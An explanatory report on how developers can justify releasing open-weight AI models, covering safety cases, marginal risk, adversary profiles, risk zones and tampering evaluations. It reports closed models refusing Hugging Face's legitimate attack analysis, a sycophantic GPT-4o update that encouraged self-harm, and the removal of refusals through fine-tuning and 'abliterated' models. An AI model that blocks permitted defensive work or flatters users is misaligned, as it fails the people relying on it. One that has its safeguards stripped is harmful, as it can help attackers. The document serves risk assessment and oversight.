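# Justifying the claim that a shared or open-weight AI model is safe to release: evidence, independent checks and accountability

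## What open release changes about a safety claim

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many different uses. Training produces the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. The usual way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset to change the model's behaviour or abilities. People also compress models to fit cheaper machines, or merge two models into one. A model made from a released one in any of these ways is a derivative.

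Many of the best-known systems, including Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects other software to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A safety claim about a closed model covers the whole service: the weights, the filters around them, the rules for accounts and the staff who can change any of this at any time. When the weights are open, the claim is about a file that strangers will run on machines the developer cannot see, including in versions that do not exist yet. The developer also needs its evidence before release, because it can change little afterwards.

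### Four arrangements that people call open or shared

The simplest arrangement is to publish the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that most frontier models labelled "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training pipeline and the data. Their guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, comes from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

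A fully open-source model must meet more conditions than an open-weight one. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reserves the term for a model with open weights and code, adequate documentation of its training data, and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. Even when a model's weights are public, its licence often doesn't grant all of these rights. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article in @IT about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

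With a gated download, the host gives the files only to people who identify themselves or accept certain terms. The developer then knows who took the first copies, but has no more technical control over those copies than over public ones. Any recipient can make the weights public by reposting the files.

In a consortium, several organisations hold or control the same weights, perhaps because they paid for the training together. Such a model is shared but not open, and the public may never get the weights. The members can still agree to monitor its use or withdraw it, but the agreement works only if every holder carries it out.

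Control over a model depends on who has its weights. Published data and code instead let outsiders check the developer's account of what went into the model.

### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Each of these steps depended on the requests passing through Anthropic's systems. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that when requests do not pass through the developer, it cannot see them, ask users who they are, or close their accounts. Tse and colleagues add that the developer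 also cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, which makes harm harder to remedy as well as to prevent.

Filters go too. Hosted models usually sit behind separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can publish such filters alongside the weights, but a user who dislikes them simply does not run them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, still sees some use for them: AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) recommends them against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as parts that other developers can build into products. Refusals that the developer has trained into the weights do at least travel with the model. People remove them all the same. Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", a trade word for models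 whose refusals someone has stripped out, as CBS News reports. (A count of search results does not show how many of these work well, or how many could do serious harm.)

A fix to an open-weight model reaches only the downstream developers who choose to install it, whereas a fix to a closed model reaches every user with their next request. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few base models, one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

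Open release also makes a model harder to recall. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights that August. When they wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped the downloads and published a better version. AISI thinks both measures are worthwhile because they slow the spread of a harmful model and make it obsolete sooner. But the copies on other people's machines would have kept working. Many ordinary users would presumably have switched to the corrected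 version, but people who wanted the fault would have been the least likely to switch, so recall is least effective against misuse.

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should set the capability levels that trigger extra caution more conservatively, because they cannot rely on later controls to correct a mistake. That seems right, though users also find prompts that get round the safeguards of closed models. Hosting a model gives the company a chance to notice these problems and respond, but it may still miss some.

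### What openness gives in return

Open release ends the developer's control over a model, but it also lets other people check the developer's claims. Outsiders can test whether the model behaves as the developer says it does, and they can attack it with the tools a real adversary would use. This scrutiny is a considerable benefit when assessing a safety claim, but much of it comes too late to change the decision to release.

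The research benefit has some systematic evidence behind it. Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that needed access to the weights. They then looked at 137 papers that used closed models. From the two samples they derived eight kinds of use:

- Five are impossible without the weights: continuing a model's general training, compressing it, combining it with others, modifying it, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware.
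- Fine-tuning and the examination of a model's internals mostly need the weights, because the access that companies sell is too limited.
- Prompting, which means putting in text and studying what comes out, works on any model.

The researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. The study drew its sample largely from well-cited publications and selected it for use of the weights, so it is good evidence of what open weights make possible but not of how much science has gained from them.

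Open weights give users local control over a model. An organisation that must keep sensitive records on its own premises can run an open-weight model there, even without an internet connection. No supplier can change or retire that copy. This matters to researchers because when a company withdraws an old version of a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it.

Open models also put downward pressure on prices and give smaller firms something to build on. In AISI's 2026 tests of hacking ability, one long run at the developers' advertised prices cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Attackers can make the same savings. But Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits some of the risk to well-resourced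 groups.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the argument from defence. AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face's investigators needed to reverse-engineer the attack. CBS News reports that advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the work because their safeguards classed it as an attempted exploit. Those safeguards exist to stop attackers, but analysing an attack can look much like preparing one. The company turned to open-weight models instead, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* names GLM-5.2 as the one it used. Because Hugging Face had the weights, it did not have to persuade a supplier of its good intentions during an emergency.

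How far the case generalises is disputed. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware crew can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. That July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. @IT reported 235 signatories by the end of the week. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. The incident shows that an open model can help a defender whom closed models have refused to help. It is weaker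 evidence that defence needs open weights, because a closed supplier could have solved the same problem by exempting verified investigators from its filters, and an intruder can also download GLM-5.2.

### How close open models are to the frontier

The gap between the best open and the best closed models affects how much risk a new open release could add. It also determines what AISI calls preparation time, the period in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without those models' safeguards.

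Several studies have estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier date when closed models performed at the same level. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses Epoch's separate cybersecurity index to estimate the lag for Z.AI's later GLM-5.3. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the government's testers ran their own hacking tests. The latest figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis that stays on one scale over time.

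| Source | Date in 2026 | What the tests cover | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 29 May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for the better of two models |
| Barry | 16 October | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | General ability | 93 days |

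Some of the spread comes from the kind of task. AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. Its main simulated network requires 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on the short tasks but got only as far as a model nearly seven months old on the network. It may lack some hacking skill, or it may lose track of a long plan, and AISI cannot tell which from the runs. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so neither test shows how the model would perform against a well-defended company.

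Timing accounts for more of it. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because another 29 days had passed. His baseline is the best closed model on public sale, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Closed models also improved unusually sharply at hacking in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which may help explain why Barry's October figure exceeds AISI's result on short tasks.

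The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, by the researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from third parties, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

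A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's finding of a four-month lag, because the strongest closed models had improved a lot in those months. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump.

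It is uncertain whether open models are catching up. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so by its tests open models had caught up somewhat by July. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of around three months in October 2025 and four the following May. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported projections that Chinese models, which make up most of the open frontier, could drop nine months behind as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs. For a release decision at the end of 2026, three to seven months seems a fair working range, with hacking ability towards the upper end.

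### Assurance and accountability

People can reasonably ask a developer that publishes weights for assurance and accountability. Assurance is the process of producing and checking evidence so that others have grounds to rely on a claim. A developer can present this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Accountability means that a named party must explain a decision, can be judged on it and faces consequences.

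Suppose a university group publishes the weights of a small chemistry model and claims it is safe to release. Two outside laboratories fine-tune it as a poisoner might, find that it adds nothing to what a library already offers, and publish their data. The group then loses its funding and disbands. The safety claim has assurance, because anyone can inspect the evidence for it, but nobody is left to answer for the release if the laboratories were wrong. Now suppose a company had published the same model, with a named director who approved the release and a contract that makes the company pay for harm, but nobody had tested an altered copy. People could question the director and sue the company, but they would have no good reason to believe the model was safe to release.

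Open release makes it harder to provide evidence that a model is safe and to hold people accountable for harm. The evidence has to cover changes that other people will make to the model later. The model also passes through a long chain of hosts and modifiers, often in several countries, which Casper and colleagues say makes it harder to determine who should answer for a harm.

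## Stating the claim: what is safe, against whom and compared with what

The claim that a model is safe to release is too vague to confirm or refute unless the developer specifies the harm, who might use the model to cause it, and what those people could already do without the model. The usual format for a claim specified this way is the safety case, which six British industries already use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) worked out how to apply this format to advanced AI.

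### How a safety case fits together

A safety case starts from a claim, such as that a model will not help anyone poison a water supply. The developer splits this claim into sub-claims that people can check one at a time, and explains why the claim follows if they are all true. Evidence, such as test results, supports the sub-claims. The case also rests on assumptions, which the developer should write down because it has not proved them. Engineers often draw this as a chart, so that a reviewer who doubts one test can see which claims depend on it. Some also give each box in the chart a probability and combine these to estimate the total risk.

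For Clymer and colleagues, the claim at the top is that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period, the deployment window, is below an acceptable level, for example 0.1%. The developer builds the case in six steps:

1. Describe the whole system and the setting in which it will run.
2. List the outcomes that must not happen.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting.
4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyse.
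5. Estimate the risk from each part on its own.
6. Estimate the risk from the parts acting together.

Open release disrupts most of these steps. The system is now a file plus whatever other people attach to it, so the developer cannot list all its parts. Clymer and colleagues suggest ruling out outcomes such as the weights leaving the company's server, but an open release does this on purpose. A developer that publishes the weights also cannot assume, as in their examples, that the weights are secure or that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will obey the terms of service.

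An open model's deployment window also has no end. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to revoke the system's certificate if it does not. Revoking an open model's certificate would not stop people from running the copies they already have. The original case therefore has to hold for as long as anyone might use the model.

### Which arguments survive publication

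Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument for safety and compare them to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues give open release as an example of such a setting, so the argument can still hold after the model is published. To make the argument, a red team (people who play the part of attackers) lists the ways someone could use the unrestricted model to cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and that a model would have to manage to be useful in any of those ways. The developer fine-tunes the model to do these tasks and finds that it still fails.

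That failure is good evidence only if three other things are true. Fine-tuning must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has. The red team must be roughly as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm. And the model must stay incapable as people modify it, which is especially hard to show for an open model. People keep finding better ways to use old models, for instance by getting them to reason step by step or connecting them to other software. The developer cannot withdraw an open model that such an advance has made dangerous, so the developer has to leave a margin of safety by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks.

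Inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous abilities. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be impossible. In the same month David Krueger, who co-wrote *Safety Cases*, told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, an inability argument shows at most that competent people tried hard to elicit the harmful ability and failed.

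In a control argument, the model could cause the harm, but monitoring, filters or isolation prevent it. Clymer and colleagues require the weights to be secure, because anyone who has them can run the model without the controls. Control arguments therefore fail once the weights are public. Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, is a partial exception because copies of the weights keep the change. But Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep verifying that the model has not relearned that knowledge, and nobody can do that for copies on other people's machines.

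A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well. This argument also requires secure weights, because people can train the good behaviour out of a model. They may even do so by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A developer can still use evidence of good behaviour to support a narrower claim about people who run the model unaltered.

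A deference argument relies on a credible AI adviser's judgment that another AI system is safe. This argument could still hold after open release, because the adviser's own weights can stay secure. But the adviser would need a reason to think the open model safe, and that reason would probably have to be the model's inability to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues think current AI systems are far from credible enough for this argument.

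Developers of open models often argue instead that the model may be able to help with harm but adds little to what people can already do. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Inkling, another open-weight model, were both released on such grounds. This argument can also hold after publication, because it doesn't rely on controlling the model. But it is a comparison, so the developer has to say what the model is being compared with.

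### A specimen claim

A short claim for an imaginary open model might read as follows:

> We claim that publishing the weights of Model M will not enable any group of up to 30 people, with $1 million and six months, to make a biological weapon that it could not have made with the models and tools public on 1 January 2027. We assume the group includes someone who can retrain a model. Our red team found 12 ways in which such a group might use M, and each depends on at least one of five planning and troubleshooting tasks. M fails all five, even after we fine-tuned it on experts' worked answers and connected it to search tools. The same fine-tuning brought out these skills in a larger model we knew had them. M also fails easier versions of each task. We assume nobody will merge M with a stronger biology model, and we make no claim about hacking, fraud or state programmes. We will withdraw this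 claim if anyone gets an altered copy of M to pass one of the five tasks.

This is mainly an inability argument. If M passed some of the tasks, the developer could still try to show that M did no better than already public models. The weakest part is the assumption about merging, because the developer cannot stop others from merging M with another model. The argument would be stronger if the developer merged M with the strongest public biology model and reported the results. The promise at the end is also weak, because withdrawing the claim would not recall the weights.

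A reviewer might accept every sentence of this and still miss a thirteenth way of using M. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that whoever decides on deployment read both. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave, who proposed it after investigating the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod.

### Naming the adversary

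The specimen gives the group's size, budget and time because a model that is no use to one person may be a great help to another. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users leave the weights as they are and rely on ready-made tools, including published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
- Skilled developers fine-tune or edit the model with public tools on a single server.
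- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

Tse and colleagues warn developers against assessing each tier separately and concluding that ordinary users pose little danger because they cannot remove the safeguards. Once one professional team has removed the safeguards and published the altered model, ordinary users can download it with almost no effort.

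Suppose 50 teams could alter a particular model in this way, and each has a 5% chance of doing so and publishing the result. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes an altered version is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should assume that everyone will have the best altered version that anyone is likely to publish. The thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which have been altered to refuse fewer requests, suggest that people are willing to share such work.

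An altered model does not bring a laboratory, money or practical experience with it, however. Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared online in August 2026, is useful here because it describes an adversary by six separate attributes. Five of them have five tiers and one has four, which makes 29 in all. Zhang fills in the scheme for two imaginary adversaries:

| Attribute | Lowest and highest tiers | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
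|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services; makes breakthroughs in AI | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools around models |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; innovative mastery | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster; an institution of 100 or more | Works alone | A few people with an informal leader |
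| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | Access to a university laboratory | Its own purpose-built systems |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day; over six months | One to six months | A day to a week |

These two adversaries need different tests, even though both might be called "moderately capable". The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps people with expertise to plan and organise the work. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, so the test should measure how much of that knowledge the model supplies over several sessions.

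For an open model, the developer should set every adversary's technical sophistication at the level of the most skilled person likely to publish an altered version. The other five attributes can still vary between adversaries. The graduate researcher, for example, would still work alone with under $1,000, but would use a model from which a professional team had already removed the refusals.

A test run on a small budget can underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. Zhang cites research by AISI in which AI systems succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text while working on them. Most attackers have little money. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. But the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent the equivalent of about $69 million on its sarin programme, so a test that assumes a typical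 budget may miss the worst plot.

Developers seldom describe their adversaries this fully. Zhang read the safety policies of 12 companies in April 2026 and found that Magic, a developer of coding models, gave one of the more detailed descriptions: a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer-science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor. Most of the detailed descriptions came from companies known for closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little of this kind.

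Zhang proposes that developers fill in a profile before they run their tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. This would stop them from choosing a convenient adversary after seeing the results. The tiers may need clearer boundaries first. Zhang puts the graduate researcher in the tier for people who run their own models, but describes this person as having minimal experience beyond basic consumer services, which fits the tier below. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, yet Zhang places it in the tier for groups that own and control theirs. If Zhang places examples inconsistently, two reviewers working separately probably would too.

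### Measuring the added risk

Once the developer has named an adversary, it can ask how much the release would add to what that adversary can already do. This is the marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the analysis into six steps. One of their two examples is the use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent:

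1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. Here they are individuals or online groups who target people they know or public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
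4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the result. Several real cases had already caused clear harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading, but platforms can act against versions made for this purpose.
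6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if the large platforms act, the misuse may move to anonymous or encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models added considerable risk in this case. They reach the opposite conclusion about automated searches for flaws in software. Attackers already had good tools for this, the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws. But the researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. After the jump in hacking ability in April 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face that July, a developer would have to repeat the analysis rather than reuse their conclusion.

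The six steps also help explain why people disagree about open models. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, some studies described a threat but did not cover existing defences. On their own, the six incomplete studies could not show that open models had increased the risk, though this does not make them wrong.

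Evidence for the fourth step often comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who do not. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research, describes early studies in which people with 2023 chatbots found information about biological weapons at about the same rate as people with only the internet. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Answering questions is far from making a weapon, and the models named in the trial were closed. Even so, a developer can no longer cite the results for 2023 chatbots as evidence that today's models provide no uplift.

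The result also depends heavily on what the developer compares the model with, which might be an internet search, the best open model already available, or the best closed model. Comparison with a closed model is the easiest to get wrong. An open model may be no more capable than a closed one and still add risk, because an attacker can use all of its abilities unmonitored. But the developer shouldn't assume that the closed model's safeguards always work, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. A fair test would compare what an attacker can get from the altered open model with what the same attacker can get from the closed model despite its safeguards.

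The adversary has to be the same on both sides of the comparison, and across studies if their results are to be compared. One laboratory might find that a model helps trained virologists only a little, while another finds that it helps novices a lot. Both could be right, but anyone who read only their summaries would think they disagreed.

Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that marginal risk is enough to decide whether to release a model. Their method does not weigh the risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

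### When small increases add up

Even a model that adds very little risk to what is already public can become part of the baseline for the next one. If every developer is allowed to add a little, the total risk can reach a level that nobody would have accepted at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog in slowly heating water.

Suppose each release may exceed the last by 5%. After n releases, the level can reach 1.05ⁿ times the original. Eight releases can raise it by about 48%, and fifteen releases can more than double it. Eight different developers could produce that 48% rise in a single year by publishing one model each, and each could truthfully report an increase of only 5%.

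No one can measure risk this exactly, and a 5% better test score does not mean 5% more risk. Real increases would also be uneven. A small improvement might have no effect for years and then supply the one skill a group of attackers lacked. The example also leaves out better defences, which the *International AI Safety Report* says could keep marginal risk low while models improve. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, risk after eight releases would be about 2% below its starting level. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether defences keep pace.

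One remedy is a fixed limit. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. For example, they might decide that no one should publish a model that can guide a novice through every stage of making a known pathogen, whatever other models can do. A fixed limit stops risk from rising through a series of small steps, but someone has to decide where to set it.

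A developer could also freeze the baseline by comparing each new model with what was public on a fixed date, say 1 January 2027, instead of with the latest release. Under a 5% rule, the eighth model could then exceed the original level by only 5%. This is simpler than agreeing on a tolerable level of risk, but if the models public on that date were already too dangerous, the rule would allow later models to be just as dangerous. The baseline would also become less realistic every year as defences and attackers' other tools improved.

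Tse and colleagues propose that developers regularly check whether the combined growth in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. These reviews would take account of new evidence, but reviewers could respond to a rise in risk by accepting it and raising the threshold. Each developer would also need to count other developers' releases, since its own may account for only a small part of the rise.

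If a competitor has already published a model that fails a test based on a fixed limit or a frozen baseline, refusing to publish an equally capable model protects almost no one, because attackers can use the competitor's. For that single decision, it seems right to consider only the risk the release adds to what is already available. This works badly as a general policy, because developers who expect one another to reason this way have little reason to hold back. A developer can at least report how its model compares both with the models available today and with those available on a fixed earlier date. Readers could then see how much risk this release adds and how much the total has risen since that date.

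Tse and colleagues decide how much scrutiny an open model needs by comparing it with the most capable closed models, a baseline that moves. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed this baseline, standard testing for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. Since the leading open models trail the best closed ones, few would ever qualify for the most intensive testing. A model could also move into the lightest category because closed models had improved, even if it was still just as dangerous.

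### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues observe that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Their framework takes its "red lines", the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, from a companion document by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. It also takes over "yellow lines", which are early signs that a developer should strengthen its precautions. To decide how much extra caution open release requires, reviewers consider four dimensions:

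- Deployment environment is where and how people use the model, including the laws and oversight that apply there.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, from a criminal to an honest mistake or a fault in the model.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards. For an open model, reviewers should judge this by the most that a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning.
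- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with secure computer systems and good public health services but not in one without them.

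The result places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, and the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line and the developer suspends the release until it has reassessed the model. If reviewers move a model to the red zone after its weights are public, only hosting platforms and the rest of society can still take measures.

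### Whether two reviewers would agree

Under the framework, a model belongs in the green zone only if the risk is also acceptable for likely modified versions, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. This requirement is precise enough that two reviewers should agree that a developer who tested only the original model has not shown that it is met. They should also agree that refusals do not make the model less capable if a few steps of fine-tuning can remove them.

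They would have more trouble choosing a zone. "Broadly acceptable" and "tolerable" have no numbers attached, and the dimensions have no common unit for comparing risk with resilience. Tse and colleagues say that reviewers should judge the four dimensions together, without a separate test for each. They also don't say how much lower the capability threshold should be for open models than for closed ones.

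Anyone can download an open model and use it almost anywhere, so two of the dimensions, the deployment environment and the possible threat sources, are often much the same for all open models. They help to explain why open models need a stricter threshold than closed ones, but most of the difference between two open models will come from capability. Resilience then determines how much capability is too much, and it is the hardest dimension to judge.

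The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of resilience against biological attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracing contacts and stockpiling vaccines. But it found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against harms from AI. Reviewers could list a country's defences but would have no good way to estimate how much they reduce the risk. They would also have to decide which country to consider, because published weights are available everywhere. Very few capable models would count as safe to release if the standard were the least prepared country, but using the developer's own country would leave the risk to people elsewhere unassessed.

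Two reviewers can follow the framework and still rate the same model differently. If a new open model hacks about as well as the best closed models did four months earlier, one reviewer might think of large software companies, which have had those four months to repair their systems with the closed models' help, and choose green. The other might think of hospitals that take a year to install updates, and choose yellow or even red. The difference matters because only green allows an immediate full release, and the developer can't undo publishing the weights.

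Civil aviation makes such disagreements easier to resolve. Clymer and colleagues reproduce an aviation table with five levels of likelihood and five of severity, in which each combination has its own cell and unacceptable cells are marked in advance. Two inspectors may still choose different cells, but they can see whether they disagree about likelihood or severity, which the three zones do not show. A developer using the zones could partly make up for this by asking two reviewers to classify the model separately and publishing both sets of reasons.

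The vagueness matters more because Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, develops models that would be assessed under it. Three of the eight named contributors work for Z.AI. The framework also presents the company's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, citing the company's own statement on X. None of this shows that the framework is wrong, and a developer's involvement may make other developers more willing to use it. But where the text leaves room for judgement, the developer will usually make the decision. An outside body could remove much of that discretion by deciding in advance which tasks an altered model must fail before it counts as green.

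## Testing the model as others could alter it

The example claim for Model M depends on the finding that M fails five tasks even after its developer has fine-tuned it to do them. To test this, the developer has to build the kinds of altered model that an adversary might build and measure what they can do, which is called a worst-case evaluation. OpenAI published a detailed one for gpt-oss in August 2025, and the AI company Thinking Machines described a narrower exercise for Inkling in July 2026. Most developers of leading open-weight models have published nothing similar.

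### Why testing the released model is not enough

A model that fails to write a working exploit during a test may still be able to write one, because other prompts might bring out the ability. Che and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testing a model with inputs gives only a lower bound on its worst possible behaviour. Open weights widen the gap between what testers find and what the model could do, because users can change the model as well as the prompt. The worst behaviour across all the versions they could make is at least as bad as that of the version tested.

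OpenAI's results for gpt-oss show how much altering a model can change its test scores. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI puts the expert score on these questions at about 20%. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than the experts. Someone who saw only the released model's score might have concluded that the model contained no useful knowledge.

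Refusals can also distort a comparison between models. The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 and the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 the same kinds of hacking task. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. Any score for Opus 4.7 would have reflected how often it refused more than how well it could hack.

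The gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them seems to grow with the model's size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured this gap in two families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models showed more dangerous ability in biochemistry and hacking once the safeguards were gone. A developer therefore cannot test the smallest model in a family and assume the result holds for the largest. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate this gap before training starts, while they can still change the model's size or spend more on safety training.

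Tse and colleagues also write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could get from the weights. Like an inability argument, this claim holds only if the testers are as good as any future attacker; otherwise, their results give only a better lower bound.

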